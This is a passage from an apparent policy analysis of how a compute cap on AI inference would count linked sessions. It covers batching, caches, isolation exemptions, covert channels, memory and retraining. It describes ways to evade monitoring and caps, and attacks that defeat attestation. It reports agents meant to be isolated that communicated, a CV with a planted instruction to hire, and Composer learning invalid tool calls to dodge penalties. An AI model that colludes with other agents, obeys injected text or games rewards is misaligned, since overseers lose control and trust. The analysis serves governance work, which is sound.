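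### Strangers in the same batch

Even the causal definition doesn't fully separate unrelated users, because requests in the same batch can slightly alter each other's arithmetic. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a long sum affects its last digits. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. The software on AI chips splits long sums in whatever way is fastest for the current batch size, so a request's results can depend on how many other requests are running with it.

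The AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect on answers in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). It gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

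*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that the differences come from the order in which the server does a token's own sums, not from the values of the other tokens in the batch. Changing the result of a stranger's computation, which is Aguirre's test, can still affect other users' replies, because that result determines whether the stranger's reply ends at this step. If it ends, the batch may shrink, which can change the rounding in everyone else's replies. Read literally, the definition therefore puts strangers in one another's graphs.

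With 256 requests in the batch, all running at the chat's speed, the rate counted for each would rise from 2 × 10^13 to about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That includes only the direct neighbours, but earlier requests affected them too, and which server a request goes to may depend on how busy the other servers are. If we traced these influences far enough, the graph of one chat could cover much of the fleet, and the causal definition would give nearly the same figure as the cluster shortcut.

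Changing the other requests in a batch usually has no effect on any one token. When Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests alone and then again in changing batches, the two versions of an answer commonly matched for hundreds of tokens. Once one token differed, though, most pairs of answers diverged almost immediately. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) treats this variation as a normal consequence of how modern servers batch requests.

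Some serving methods would, by design, let other requests in a batch influence an output. Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested one on mixture-of-experts models in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*. Each token keeps its few most important experts and adds others only if another request in the batch has already made the server load them. When each token had only three experts instead of the usual eight, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Adding experts already loaded for other requests raised the score to 58.6%, close to the unmodified model's 60.2%. In a live service, strangers' questions would then affect which parts of the model answered yours, and how well, without any cooperation between you.

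A provider can remove the rounding effect, but this slows the server a lot. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, found that fixing the order of every sum cut the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%. Their system reads each prompt separately and pads every decode batch to the same size, so the faster software always splits the sums the same way. They proved that a reply then contains the same tokens whatever else is running, and measured 15% to 324% more output than with fixed-order sums. The system is meant for large offline jobs, because padding wastes most of the work when few requests are active.

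That proof is the sort of clear reason for believing in independence that Aguirre asks for. But it would be odd for a cap on computing to make chatbots use more chips just to eliminate rounding differences. It makes more sense to write the rule so that rounding doesn't count.

### Pages that other AIs wrote

An agent that looks something up on the web will often bring another AI's work into its graph. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages and estimated that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. At that rate, an agent that read ten random pages would find such text on at least one of them 94% of the time. Agents probably favour well-connected sites, but the share was still 11.6% among the most central sites, which gives a 71% chance for ten random pages.

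Most of these pages would add little. With the chatbot's model, writing a 1,000-token page takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP, twice as much as the 500-token answer. Results that took far more computation cause the problem. A thousand agents running for a week at a combined 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s use 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Suppose they publish a proof, and a year later a chatbot reads it and answers a question about it in 5 seconds. The answer's graph then includes all of the agents' computation, and the formula gives 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 24 times Aguirre's cap, although neither the agents nor the chatbot ran anywhere near the cap.

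Aguirre's plan for attested figures would help with the tracing, but it wouldn't stop shared sources from being counted repeatedly. If every AI output eventually carried a certified FLOP count, a model could add up the counts on whatever it read. But if 1,000 agents each drew on the same document, which took 10^18 FLOP to produce, their coordinator's total would include 10^21 FLOP for that document alone. To prevent this, the certificates would have to identify the computations as well as total them. They would also be lost whenever someone pasted the text without them.

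### How much a human has to change

Much of this tracing would end early if a person had made a "significant" change to the text in between, but Aguirre doesn't define that term. In a long chat, the user might type a detailed correction or just "go on". If "go on" counts as a significant change, every turn starts a new graph; otherwise, the graph may reach back to the start of the conversation.

In one of his examples, a developer trains several models and discards some on the basis of human judgement, and the discarded ones don't count. By the same logic, if a person picked the best of 1,000 AI drafts, only that draft's computation would count towards the total, but if a program picked the same draft, the computation for all 1,000 would count. A company could therefore lower its total by hiring people to pick drafts.

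There is a reasonable case for some human cut-off, because Aguirre wants to stop AI from outrunning people's ability to supervise it. Suppose one person reads the thousand reports before the coordinator sees them. Reading all 750,000 words at 250 words a minute takes 50 hours. This slows the project to human speed, and its 10^19 FLOP spread over those 50 hours average only about 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. A rule could therefore require that someone had enough time to read the material and the power to reject or rewrite it. Applying the rule would still take judgement, but an inspector could at least check it against timestamps.

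### What happens when everything counts by default

Security researchers have tried a similar default in information-flow control, which attaches labels such as "confidential" to data and passes them on to anything the data influences. With language models, nobody can easily tell which parts of a prompt affected the reply, so the cautious rule is to give the reply every label in the prompt. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the result a "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label.

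In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread among agents. The agents shared tasks of up to 20 steps, and some steps involved sensitive data. An agent that received labelled information kept the label. Labels spread least when agents could send results directly to the agents that needed them, because a message sent through an intermediary labelled the intermediary too. Giving sensitive steps to particular agents also reduced the spread. But labels kept spreading even when the links between agents were ideal for each task, and the researchers concluded that systems also need a way to remove labels.

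For a cap, the label would list the computations behind a text. If each agent in Forum reads 50 posts by different agents before writing, the graph includes up to 50^3 = 125,000 agents three steps back, about two thirds of Moltbook's active population. This would not break any limit at Moltbook's present scale, but a regulator could learn very little from the graph about which agents were working together.

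### Possible repairs

Setting a minimum amount of influence would remove the weakest links. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures influence in bits by slightly altering the model's internal representation of part of a prompt and calculating how far the probabilities of the next token shift. In the paper's example, an AI screening job applicants reads a CV containing a planted instruction to hire the candidate. The instruction had an influence of 82 bits on the recommendation, compared with 27 for the employer's real criteria and 16 for neutral text.

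A threshold of 20 bits would exclude the neutral text and probably batch effects too. The 80 versions of the Feynman answer can reveal at most log2(80), or about 6.3 bits, about conditions on the server, though this isn't strictly the same measure.

But influence is a poor measure of which computation should count. Suppose 1,000 agents search for a proof, and 999 report failure while one succeeds. The final answer depends almost entirely on the successful report, so a threshold on influence could exclude 99.9% of a search that a cap ought to count.

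*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes another approach. The operator works out which messages influenced a reply, then generates it again from those alone, so the new reply can't draw on the others. In the proof search, however, the operator would leave out the 999 failures, and the count would again omit their computation.

A time window would solve the problem of old web pages. The rule would count only computation in the graph from, say, the last hour, and divide it by one hour. The chatbot that read a year-old proof would return to an ordinary rate, and holding back an answer would no longer lower the peak. But groups could comply by sharing their results late. Ten groups, each running at 10^20 FLOP/s, could work on one project at a combined 10^21 FLOP/s as long as each received the others' results more than an hour after the computation that produced them.

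A one-day window would make that delay much more harmful to a fast-moving project. It would also allow bigger bursts. A day's allowance at the cap is 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a large enough fleet could use it all in one hour at 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A regulator could apply both windows, with a somewhat higher limit for the short one.

A rule could count only intended channels, such as messages, shared files and databases that an operator has set up for communication. This would exclude rounding effects completely, but it would also miss any communication that nobody planned. Gregory and colleagues recount that OpenAI's agents communicated over shared channels in the July 2026 incident. If those channels were not meant for that use, the rule would have counted each agent separately when counting them together mattered most.

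A safer rule would count any channel that carried content from one session to another, intended or not, and combine this with the time windows. Strangers in a batch would stay separate because none of their text reaches the others. Team and Mixed would count in full, including the failed searches, and Forum would count to the extent that its agents had read one another's recent posts. The regulator would still need the operators' records to find out who or what wrote the text that reached a session through a web search or a customer's database, and when.

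## Exempting sessions that cannot affect one another

An operator could avoid much of that tracing by showing that text from one session never reaches another. Aguirre's definition already leaves out computations that are clearly independent of the output, and a cap could turn the idea into an exemption:

A regulator does not count two sessions together if the operator shows that neither can pass content to the other, or to a common third session or program, faster than a set rate.

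Without the clause about a third session, the exemption would depend only on whether any two agents can affect each other. A firm could then escape the cap by cutting the links between its agents while keeping their links to a coordinator. For example, a thousand agents might search for a proof without any contact, and a coordinator might then read all their reports. No agent can affect another, but they are all doing parts of one search.

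The set rate is there because perfect isolation is hardly possible on shared hardware. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) applies a strict standard from computer security called noninterference, which requires that nothing one customer of an AI service sees, including when each token arrives, depends on another customer's secret. Almost any shared server would fail this standard if it covered everything the other customer does, because a busy server answers everyone more slowly. For the purposes of a cap, slower replies are harmless unless someone uses the delays to send information.

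### The channels between sessions

Sessions can affect one another through at least six channels, and a provider controls some of them much better than others.

| Channel | How content passes | What the provider can close without breaking the product |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cache | One customer's prompt speeds up another's identical prompt | All of it between customers, with a separate cache for each |
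| Files and databases | One session writes and another reads | Links between customers in storage it hosts, but not a customer's own database |
| Tools | Two sessions use a program that keeps traces of earlier use | Tools it runs itself, with a fresh copy for each session |
| Direct messages | One agent sends text to another | Messages between customers, but agent teams need messages among themselves |
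| Open internet | One session posts something and another finds it | Most posting, but not reading, which web search needs |
| The user | A person or program copies text between windows | Nothing |

(Memory that carries over from one chat to the next is a further link, even between chats months apart.)

A session that is allowed to search the web but not to post can still send text to a site, because fetching a page sends the site the page's address, which can contain text. The provider could prevent this by serving pages from an archive, but then its chatbot couldn't look up today's news.

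Links made by users seem the hardest to prevent, since nobody can stop a person from pasting an answer from one session into another. But a rule can safely ignore copying by hand, because a person can keep only a few sessions going. Twenty chats at 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s each use 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s in total, or 1/250,000 of Aguirre's cap. A program can copy text among ten thousand sessions, though, and its requests may look to the provider like those of any other customer's software.

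The exemption therefore suits plain chat much better than agents. An agent without shared files, tools or internet access is isolated, but it can't do most of the work people buy agents to do.

### Leaks through shared caches

Researchers have studied caches more than any other channel, usually because of privacy. Since a server replies sooner when it can reuse cached work, a fast reply can reveal that another customer recently sent the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces three published attacks to servers looking up cached work by its text without checking whose it was. Tying each cache entry to the account that created it removes the problem between accounts.

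Commercial services already do something like this. Anthropic promises in its documentation page *Prompt caching* that different organisations never share a cache, even when their prompts are identical. On some platforms, it also keeps separate caches for the workspaces within an organisation. According to the page, caching doesn't change the model's reply, so a shared cache would affect only the timing of another customer's answer.

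Separate caches reduce speed somewhat. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that defences of this kind raised the typical wait for a first token by roughly 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. Yan and Zhang's alternative keeps one shared cache and delays the replies to suspicious requests, so that a fast answer looks like a slow one. Sun and Xiao are sceptical of defences that disguise only the fast request, because the time saved on it also lets the requests queued behind it finish sooner, which can reveal that the text was cached. More generally, they proved that any benefit customers can observe from one another's cached text also reveals information, so if nothing may leak, only the provider can keep the savings.

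These leaks are a minor worry for a cap. Timing a reply reveals the answer to about one yes-or-no question, so sending a proof this way would be very slow. But it would be odd to exempt customers from counting because they are isolated while leaving open a channel that providers know how to close.

The boundary of a cache matters more. Sun and Xiao point out that separating caches by account does not separate people who share an account, and a reseller may serve thousands of people through one. They recommend giving each group that needs protection from the others its own cache, and having whoever knows the boundaries between groups pass them down. For Strangers, the ten million unrelated chats, that could be the reseller.

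Privacy researchers also assume that the victim wants to keep a secret. Under a cap, two agents on the same team may both try to communicate, and their owner may want them to. Even if a barrier reliably protects one customer from another, that doesn't show it would stop those two agents from communicating.

### What an outsider could check

A regulator would want some evidence, beyond the provider's promise, that the servers keep customers separate. Confidential computing can supply part of that evidence. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area of a machine whose contents the hardware encrypts so that even the machine's administrators can't read them. The hardware also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. An inspector elsewhere can check that signature against the manufacturer's key, a process called remote attestation. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing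 Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this protection now covers prompts, caches and replies in the memory of AI chips and on the links between them.

In principle, an inspector could confirm that a server runs a program known to separate its customers' caches and delete their data afterwards. Apple runs a service built on similar promises. Its design document, *Private Cloud Compute*, requires "stateless computation", in which a server uses personal data only to fulfil the user's request and keeps none of it, even in logs. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google's cloud with NVIDIA chips, under the same requirements. A company other than the cloud provider can also do the checking. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a Google service whose customers can have Intel verify the attestations.

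But a stateless server is weak evidence that agents cannot affect one another. Team's coordinating program could run on the firm's own computers, collect each agent's reply, and put it into the next agent's prompt. The servers would keep no data between requests, yet the ten thousand agents would work together as well as before. The regulator would also lose the logs it might have used to detect this coordination.

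Attestation is also weaker when the operator is the suspect. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the hardware isn't secure by design against someone with physical access, so its users have to trust the cloud company to guard the machines. *πCreds* (2026) notes that physical attacks have proved a practical way to extract the signing keys, which makes the attestations worthless. A cap could give the company with the best access to the machines the strongest reason to cheat.

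Other gaps are less dramatic. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) reports that nobody has systematically studied leaks through caches and memory access inside this kind of hardware. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, concludes that users can't yet fully verify any private AI cloud. Ansari rated twenty ways of governing inference and found that fifteen already had commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a company or agency with a state's resources.

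A more direct test is to rerun part of a session by itself. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how inspectors could record a server's traffic, pick some requests at random, and recompute the replies with the model the company says it is using. If the recorded input alone produces the same reply, no hidden message from another session can have changed it. This test is close to the definition of isolation, and it doesn't depend on secret keys inside the chips.

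Clymer estimates that current prototypes leave about 1% of output unexplained, partly because of the rounding effects that make shared servers unpredictable. Inspectors would also need the model's weights and some of its users' text. A commenter on the post called sharing weights with an adversary "a tough ask". Clymer agreed, but pointed to research on splitting a model so that inspectors could recompute one part without learning what the whole model does.

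Even exact recomputation checks only what happens on the server. It shows that the input was enough to produce the reply, but the input may contain a report that another agent wrote a second earlier.

### Small groups of chips with little traffic between them

A regulator could divide a data centre into small groups of chips and limit the traffic between them, instead of inspecting software. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (August 2026) gives the most detailed design for this. Lucid designed it to detect and deter the training of new frontier models, and the paper makes no claim about whether sessions are independent.

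Each group, or "pod", is just large enough to serve an existing model. In the example, a pod is a rack of 72 GPUs running a model with an estimated 6 trillion parameters. A device on the rack's external connection limits traffic to one gigabit, or 125 megabytes, per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router sends every request to a pod at random, and pods can't contact one another directly. Separate software outside the pods runs web searches and other tools, then submits the results as new requests. An agent's next step would usually reach a different pod, so the servers would have to reread its history more often.

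Training is much harder under these conditions, because it needs far more traffic between chips and a model ten times the size of today's largest wouldn't fit in one pod. Lucid estimates that training such a model would take at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. An AI model produced the analysis behind this estimate, which assumes that the inspectors control which pods belong to which router. If the operator controlled this instead, the multiple could fall to about 25.

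Lucid also acknowledges that nobody had yet built the design or tested it by attacking it, and that recomputing outputs would give stronger guarantees if it worked. The estimates don't cover smaller models, fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) inside one pod. The design also needs cameras, inspections and protection against hidden wireless links, and Lucid leaves the full analysis of physical security to later work.

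The limit is far too loose for an inference cap. It allows 125 megabytes per second, or about 31 million tokens per second at roughly four bytes per token, while Lucid expects a busy pod to write about 100,000. Agents could share everything they wrote and use about a third of one percent of the allowance. Random routing wouldn't hinder them either, because each reply returns to the outside software that asked for it, which can pass it on. A pod reading prompts at full load performs about 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s by Lucid's figures, so roughly 280 pods working on one project could together reach Aguirre's cap, while each pod alone would appear far below it.

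Clymer considers a much tighter limit of 100 kilobytes per second for each server rack. The calculation starts from 480 trillion tokens a month at Google and about 3 million H100-equivalent chips, or 30,000 racks of 100:

480 trillion tokens / 2.6 million seconds / 30,000 racks ≈ 6,000 tokens per second per rack

That is a little over 20 kilobytes of text per second, which matches the post's figure for data. (The post also gives 12 billion tokens per second per rack, but this is probably a mistake, since that much text would be about 48 gigabytes.) So 100 kilobytes would leave room for ordinary use at that level of traffic. Google's total for May 2026 was nearly seven times higher, which would be about 160 kilobytes per second if the company had added no racks.

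Team could work comfortably within the tighter limit. Its 100,000 chips would fill 1,000 racks, with ten agents on each. Every agent could send 2,500 tokens per second, or a 1,000-token report every 0.4 seconds. A coordinator with a rack to itself could receive one such report from each of the 10,000 agents in under seven minutes.

The bandwidth limit would slow ten million strangers' chats before it slowed a team's agents working on one project, even though the chats are the harmless fleet. At 10^13 FLOP/s and 100 billion active parameters, each chat handles 50 tokens per second. The fleet of chats would need about 2 megabytes per second for each rack, twenty times what the limit allows. The team's agents could use less bandwidth by keeping their failed attempts on the rack and sending out only results.

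Clymer doubts that such limits would reliably stop training either. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is generating attempts at a task, which is itself inference, and a company could do the remaining calculations in a hidden data centre. It could also train thousands of small experimental models, one on each rack, and send out only the results. That research would need very little traffic, and it is the kind of work Aguirre wants a cap to slow.

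### Declared and tested isolation

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluator METR, found that the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that communicated in the July 2026 incident were meant to be isolated from one another. An operator can sincerely believe its agents are isolated and be wrong, because its list of closed channels includes only those someone thought of.

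The American government has dealt with this problem before, in a series of computer security manuals called *The Rainbow Books*. They include a guide to covert channels, which are ways to pass information through parts of a computer not intended for communication. The guide allows some leakage and cites suggested limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. Faster channels should be removed where possible, any that remain should be slowed and monitored, and those below 0.1 bits per second can be ignored.

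It also warns that these figures have no firm justification and that the right limit depends on the threat. A channel of 10,000 bits per second may be tolerable when the secret is a huge collection of satellite images, but even at 0.1 bits per second, a 64-bit encryption key would leak in less than 11 minutes.

The exemption's rate limit should apply to everything a session or program can receive from the others combined. At one bit per second, a single agent would take about nine hours to send a 1,000-token report, but ten thousand agents sending at that rate to the same coordinator would together deliver about 300 tokens of text per second. Even with a combined limit, one bit can be valuable if it shows the coordinator which of ten thousand attempts succeeded, so the limit would have to be lower for work of that kind.

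The guide requires the developer to search thoroughly for channels, measure or estimate the fastest rate of each, and document the results. After the developer has closed or slowed a channel, someone must measure its rate on the real system instead of estimating it. The measurements assume that the sender and receiver cooperate and that nobody else is using the machine, which suits agents on one team better than the usual privacy test does.

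An AI inspector could run a similar test by placing capable agents in two supposedly isolated sessions, giving one a random number, and rewarding both if the other can report it. A week of failed attempts wouldn't prove that no channel exists, but it would be much better evidence of isolation than a diagram. The inspector would have to repeat the test when the provider changed its software or released a more capable model, since a new model might find a channel that the old one missed.

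The burden of proof should fall on whoever asks for the exemption. They know how the system works and can change it, while a regulator would otherwise have to find a hidden channel before it could count anything. The main objection is that no provider could examine every pair of chats, since the ten million chats in Strangers make about 50 trillion pairs. But the provider wouldn't need to examine them one by one, because a test of the serving system covers every chat that runs on it with the same tools and settings.

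The burden of proof should vary with the circumstances. If the law counts each customer separately by default, a provider shouldn't have to prove that two strangers' sessions are independent just because both can search the web. The exemption would matter mainly within one customer's account or the provider's own research, where somebody has both a reason to combine sessions and the means to do it.

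An exemption should also end when anyone finds a working channel between sessions, even an unintended one, and the regulator should count the sessions together from then on. The regulator probably shouldn't fine an operator who tested properly and reported the channel promptly, since a fine for every discovery would discourage operators from looking.

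## Memory and training on user data as links between sessions

Providers create some links between sessions on purpose. A chatbot may keep notes about its user, agents in one office may share notes, and a company may train its next model on conversations with millions of people. Training alone could disqualify almost every consumer chatbot from the isolation exemption, because the exemption excludes sessions that pass content to a common program, and the software that trains the next model is such a program. But some of these links pass content in seconds and others take months, and only some connect the sessions of strangers.

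### Memory within one account

A chatbot can remember something without changing its weights. The service saves text about the user and adds the relevant parts to the prompt of a later chat. ChatGPT began doing this in April 2024, mostly when users asked it to. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that summarizes past conversations. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a version for hundreds of millions of users. This version needs about a fifth of the earlier computation for each free account.

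Anthropic's Claude used to summarise conversations after they ended. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, it now saves topics during a chat, so the user's next conversation can draw on them. This memory is on by default for consumer accounts. Google's chatbot, Gemini, can also use a user's saved chats to personalise replies, according to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

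None of this links different people's sessions unless they share an account. It could help one person's thousand sessions work together, but a rule that counts by customer includes them all in one total anyway. Under such a rule, memory matters only when a customer asks a regulator to count unrelated projects separately. The customer would then have to keep each project's memory separate, which ChatGPT already allows. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a project-only setting that lets chats in a project refer to one another but passes nothing between them and chats outside it.

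### Memory shared at work

Claude Tag is an agent that works in Slack, a workplace messaging service. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* announces a beta for business customers, each of whom connects the agent to their own Slack workspace. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, notes the agent makes in one public channel are available throughout the workspace. In a private channel, it can read the workspace's notes, but the notes it makes there stay in that channel. OpenAI's similar agents, described in *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), belong to a team and keep what they learn as colleagues use and correct them.

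Developers can link agents more closely still. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes file stores that many agents can use at once. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a later addition, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and passes lessons from one agent to others. Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, found that its agents' completion rates rose about sixfold with this process. Anthropic doesn't describe the test, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from agents learning from one another.

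These products mostly link colleagues, whom the customer rule would again count together. The exception is a developer who sells an agent to the public and attaches one memory store to all its customers' sessions. In Anthropic's example, the shared store is read-only and each user has a separate store for new notes, so one user's notes can't reach another directly. But if the developer also ran the scheduled review over everybody's sessions and let it write to the shared store, strangers would be linked within a day. An inspector could detect this from the service's logs, which record the agent and session each memory came from.

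### Retraining on conversations

Periodic retraining does link the sessions of different users. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train on consumer conversations under some conditions. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's notice set out those conditions.

| Company | When it may train on consumer chats | Chats it leaves out | Business customers |
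|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | Temporary chats | No training by default |
| Google | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Temporary chats, and chats with the setting off unless the user sends feedback | No training outside the customer's own domain without permission |
| Anthropic | If the user allows it, or if a safety system flags the chat | Incognito chats | Separate terms |

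The link created by training on user data is hard to undo. A user can withdraw permission, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* explains that the data stays in finished models and in training runs already under way. If a user gives permission, Anthropic may also keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) partly shows how much a model can learn this way. Its method uses the user's next message as a hint. Suppose a user asks for YES or NO, gets a full sentence, and complains. Given the complaint, the model recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer. Training then makes the model less likely to produce the tokens whose probability fell and more likely to produce those whose probability rose.

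The researchers trained four small open-weight models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. These are modest gains from a small dataset. The users in those conversations were talking to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so training on user data can link one company's users to another developer's model.

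### Weights that change during use

Some services now retrain so often that the weights change while customers are working. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company behind the coding tool Cursor updates its Composer model as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens from live use, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, and tests the new version before release. In comparisons among live users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

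*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a service for agents that looks like an ordinary chat API but trains the model in the background on stored records of its earlier attempts. On an adversarial task, updating the weights helped more with later scenarios, and caused less forgetting, than leaving past experience in the prompt. Neither approach is best for everything. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning during use was the most effective way to keep a model's knowledge current, but that noisy rewards easily disrupted it.

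A model can train on a single question before answering it. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* found 87 papers on this kind of training during deployment. Whether the training links sessions depends on what happens to the new weights afterwards, a condition that *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) calls persistence. If the server discards the update after the reply, no other session is affected. If it saves the update in an adapter for one customer, only that customer's later sessions change. The update links unrelated users' sessions only if it is saved in weights those users share.

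Even when a model is trained on user data, the link between sessions may be weaker for some users than for others. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) aims to limit each lesson to the kinds of task it applies to, so a correction to someone's legal drafting need not change replies about cooking.

### Delay and the amount of information

A useful measure of how tightly a link couples sessions is how many times a result can pass through it before the work is finished:

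rounds = length of the project / delay

The delays below are rough. Five hours is Composer's best figure, while one minute for memory and three months for retraining are assumptions.

| Link | Whom it joins | Delay | Rounds in an hour | Rounds in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One user's memory | That user's chats | 1 minute | 60 | 43,200 |
| Workplace memory | Colleagues and their agents | 1 minute | 60 | 43,200 |
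| Weights updated during use | Everyone who shares the weights | 5 hours | 0 | 144 |
| Periodic retraining | Everyone who uses the next model | 3 months | 0 | 0 |

So retraining can't coordinate a team that finishes its job in a month or less. Composer's updates can't help with an hour-long job either, but a month-long project could in principle benefit from 144 of them.

The amount and form of the information also matter. A memory note can carry a lemma from one agent to another word for word, whereas training mixes everyone's sessions together. If a Composer cycle uses five billion tokens, a session of 50,000 tokens supplies one part in 100,000. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is so noisy that they need large batches to make progress. A lemma from one session might still reach another agent through training, but a team couldn't rely on it.

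Behaviour that earns rewards in many sessions passes to later sessions much more easily, even when nobody wanted it. Composer learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training software discarded those examples instead of penalising them. It also learned to ask clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, and it would have made far fewer edits if the developers hadn't changed the reward. In both cases, the model learned a habit from many people's sessions that could affect any later user.

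Retraining is therefore a poor way to run a team but a good way to combine lessons from millions of people. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the cycle that could follow, in which a better model produces better sessions and those sessions train a better model. This is close to the runaway that Aguirre fears, but a count of FLOP/s wouldn't measure it well, because a small service that updated every five hours could complete more cycles than a huge one that retrained once a year.

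### A year of conversations as training data

Slow links matter more for Aguirre's other limit, 10^27 FLOP for all the computation behind an output. Consider a service running at 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, slightly above the higher estimate for Google in May 2026. In a year, it performs

2.5 × 10^20 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^27 FLOP

If the company trains its next model on all those conversations, their computation enters the new model's causal graph. The computation counted toward every answer from that model would then be about eight times the permitted total, before counting the training run. The company would reach the limit with about 46 days of conversations, or with a full year's if those conversations accounted for only an eighth of the service's computation. Training a smaller model on the new one's replies wouldn't bring the total back under the limit, because the same computation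 would be in the smaller model's causal graph.

Aguirre's cut-off for significant human changes might apply here, because users choose the subject, supply facts and complain about bad answers. In the method from Kleine Buening and colleagues, the training signal comes entirely from the user's next message, and the researchers excluded about 6,000 conversations that had no follow-up. If an engaged user always ends the chain, most of the 8 × 10^27 FLOP is no longer counted.

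The opposing argument is stronger, at least when the provider trains on the model's own replies. A complaint usually leaves the old reply as it was, but the training software still uses both, and a different reply would have produced different weights. In the examples, Aguirre also counts the computation used to prepare data for fine-tuning and, when a small model learns from a larger one, the larger model's training. Training on a chatbot's replies is similar.

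On a fair reading, the user's own words would carry no computational history, but the model's replies would keep theirs unless a person had substantially rewritten them. A provider that trained only on users' questions would not have to count the computation behind the old replies. Training on the better responses that Google's human reviewers sometimes suggest would also break the link to earlier computation. Composer's method would preserve the link, because it rewards or penalises the model's own actions. The exception for human text would apply even less to coding agents, since most of the text in their sessions comes from the model and its tools.

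This reading follows the definition, but the result is hard to defend as policy. A year of answering requests for recipes and homework help wouldn't make a model as capable as a training run of 8 × 10^27 FLOP would. The EU's test of purpose would work better, because it would count replies that a company generates to train a model but not replies to ordinary customers. A company could abuse this test by running a free chatbot mainly to collect training data, so a regulator would need to see how the company chose which requests to run.

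### Possible rules for learning services

One option is to ignore links that take longer than a set time. This suits a limit on rate, because a team can't coordinate through a channel that opens only after its work is done. The rule is also easy to check from the dates of memory entries and model releases. With a threshold of one day, ordinary retraining would leave the chats in Strangers as separate systems. But a company could delay five-hour updates so that they were 25 hours apart and still complete 28 in a 30-day month. That pace is slow for a team of agents, but it may not be for a model that is helping to improve itself.

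Another option is to count updates only as training, which fits the EU's treatment of a provider's later changes to its own model. The provider could easily total the computation, but this rule would rarely restrict anyone. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, so an update on five billion tokens would take about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. Updating every five hours for a year would add about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or half a percent of Aguirre's limit.

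A regulator that left training out of the inference rate would also create a loophole. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) argues that the line between inference and training is turning into a range of update speeds. A model that trains on a question before answering it does part of its problem-solving in the update, and the operator could label that part as training to stay under the cap. The update's computation should therefore count towards the rate of the session it serves, and also towards the model's total if the new weights persist.

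The strictest option would withdraw the exemption from any service that learns across users. Its supporters could say that a model which improves from everyone's use is one learning system, even if the chats seem separate. Providers could keep the exemption by not training on users' data, and they already record which users allow it. But this rule would count Strangers as a single system at 10^20 FLOP/s even though training may take months to link one user's chats to another's. The consumer chatbots in the table above would probably lose the exemption, while most business services would keep it. Users who opted out would still be using a model trained on other users' data, so a regulator would also have to decide whether using such a model without contributing data is enough to lose the exemption.

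Counting updates as training, with that loophole closed, seems the best default. The exemption should still end when one customer's text can reach another's session within a day, as it could through a shared memory store. Frequent updates to shared weights are a harder case because they change the model's general behavior more than they carry specific messages between sessions. Treating all users as one team would exaggerate how closely their sessions work together.

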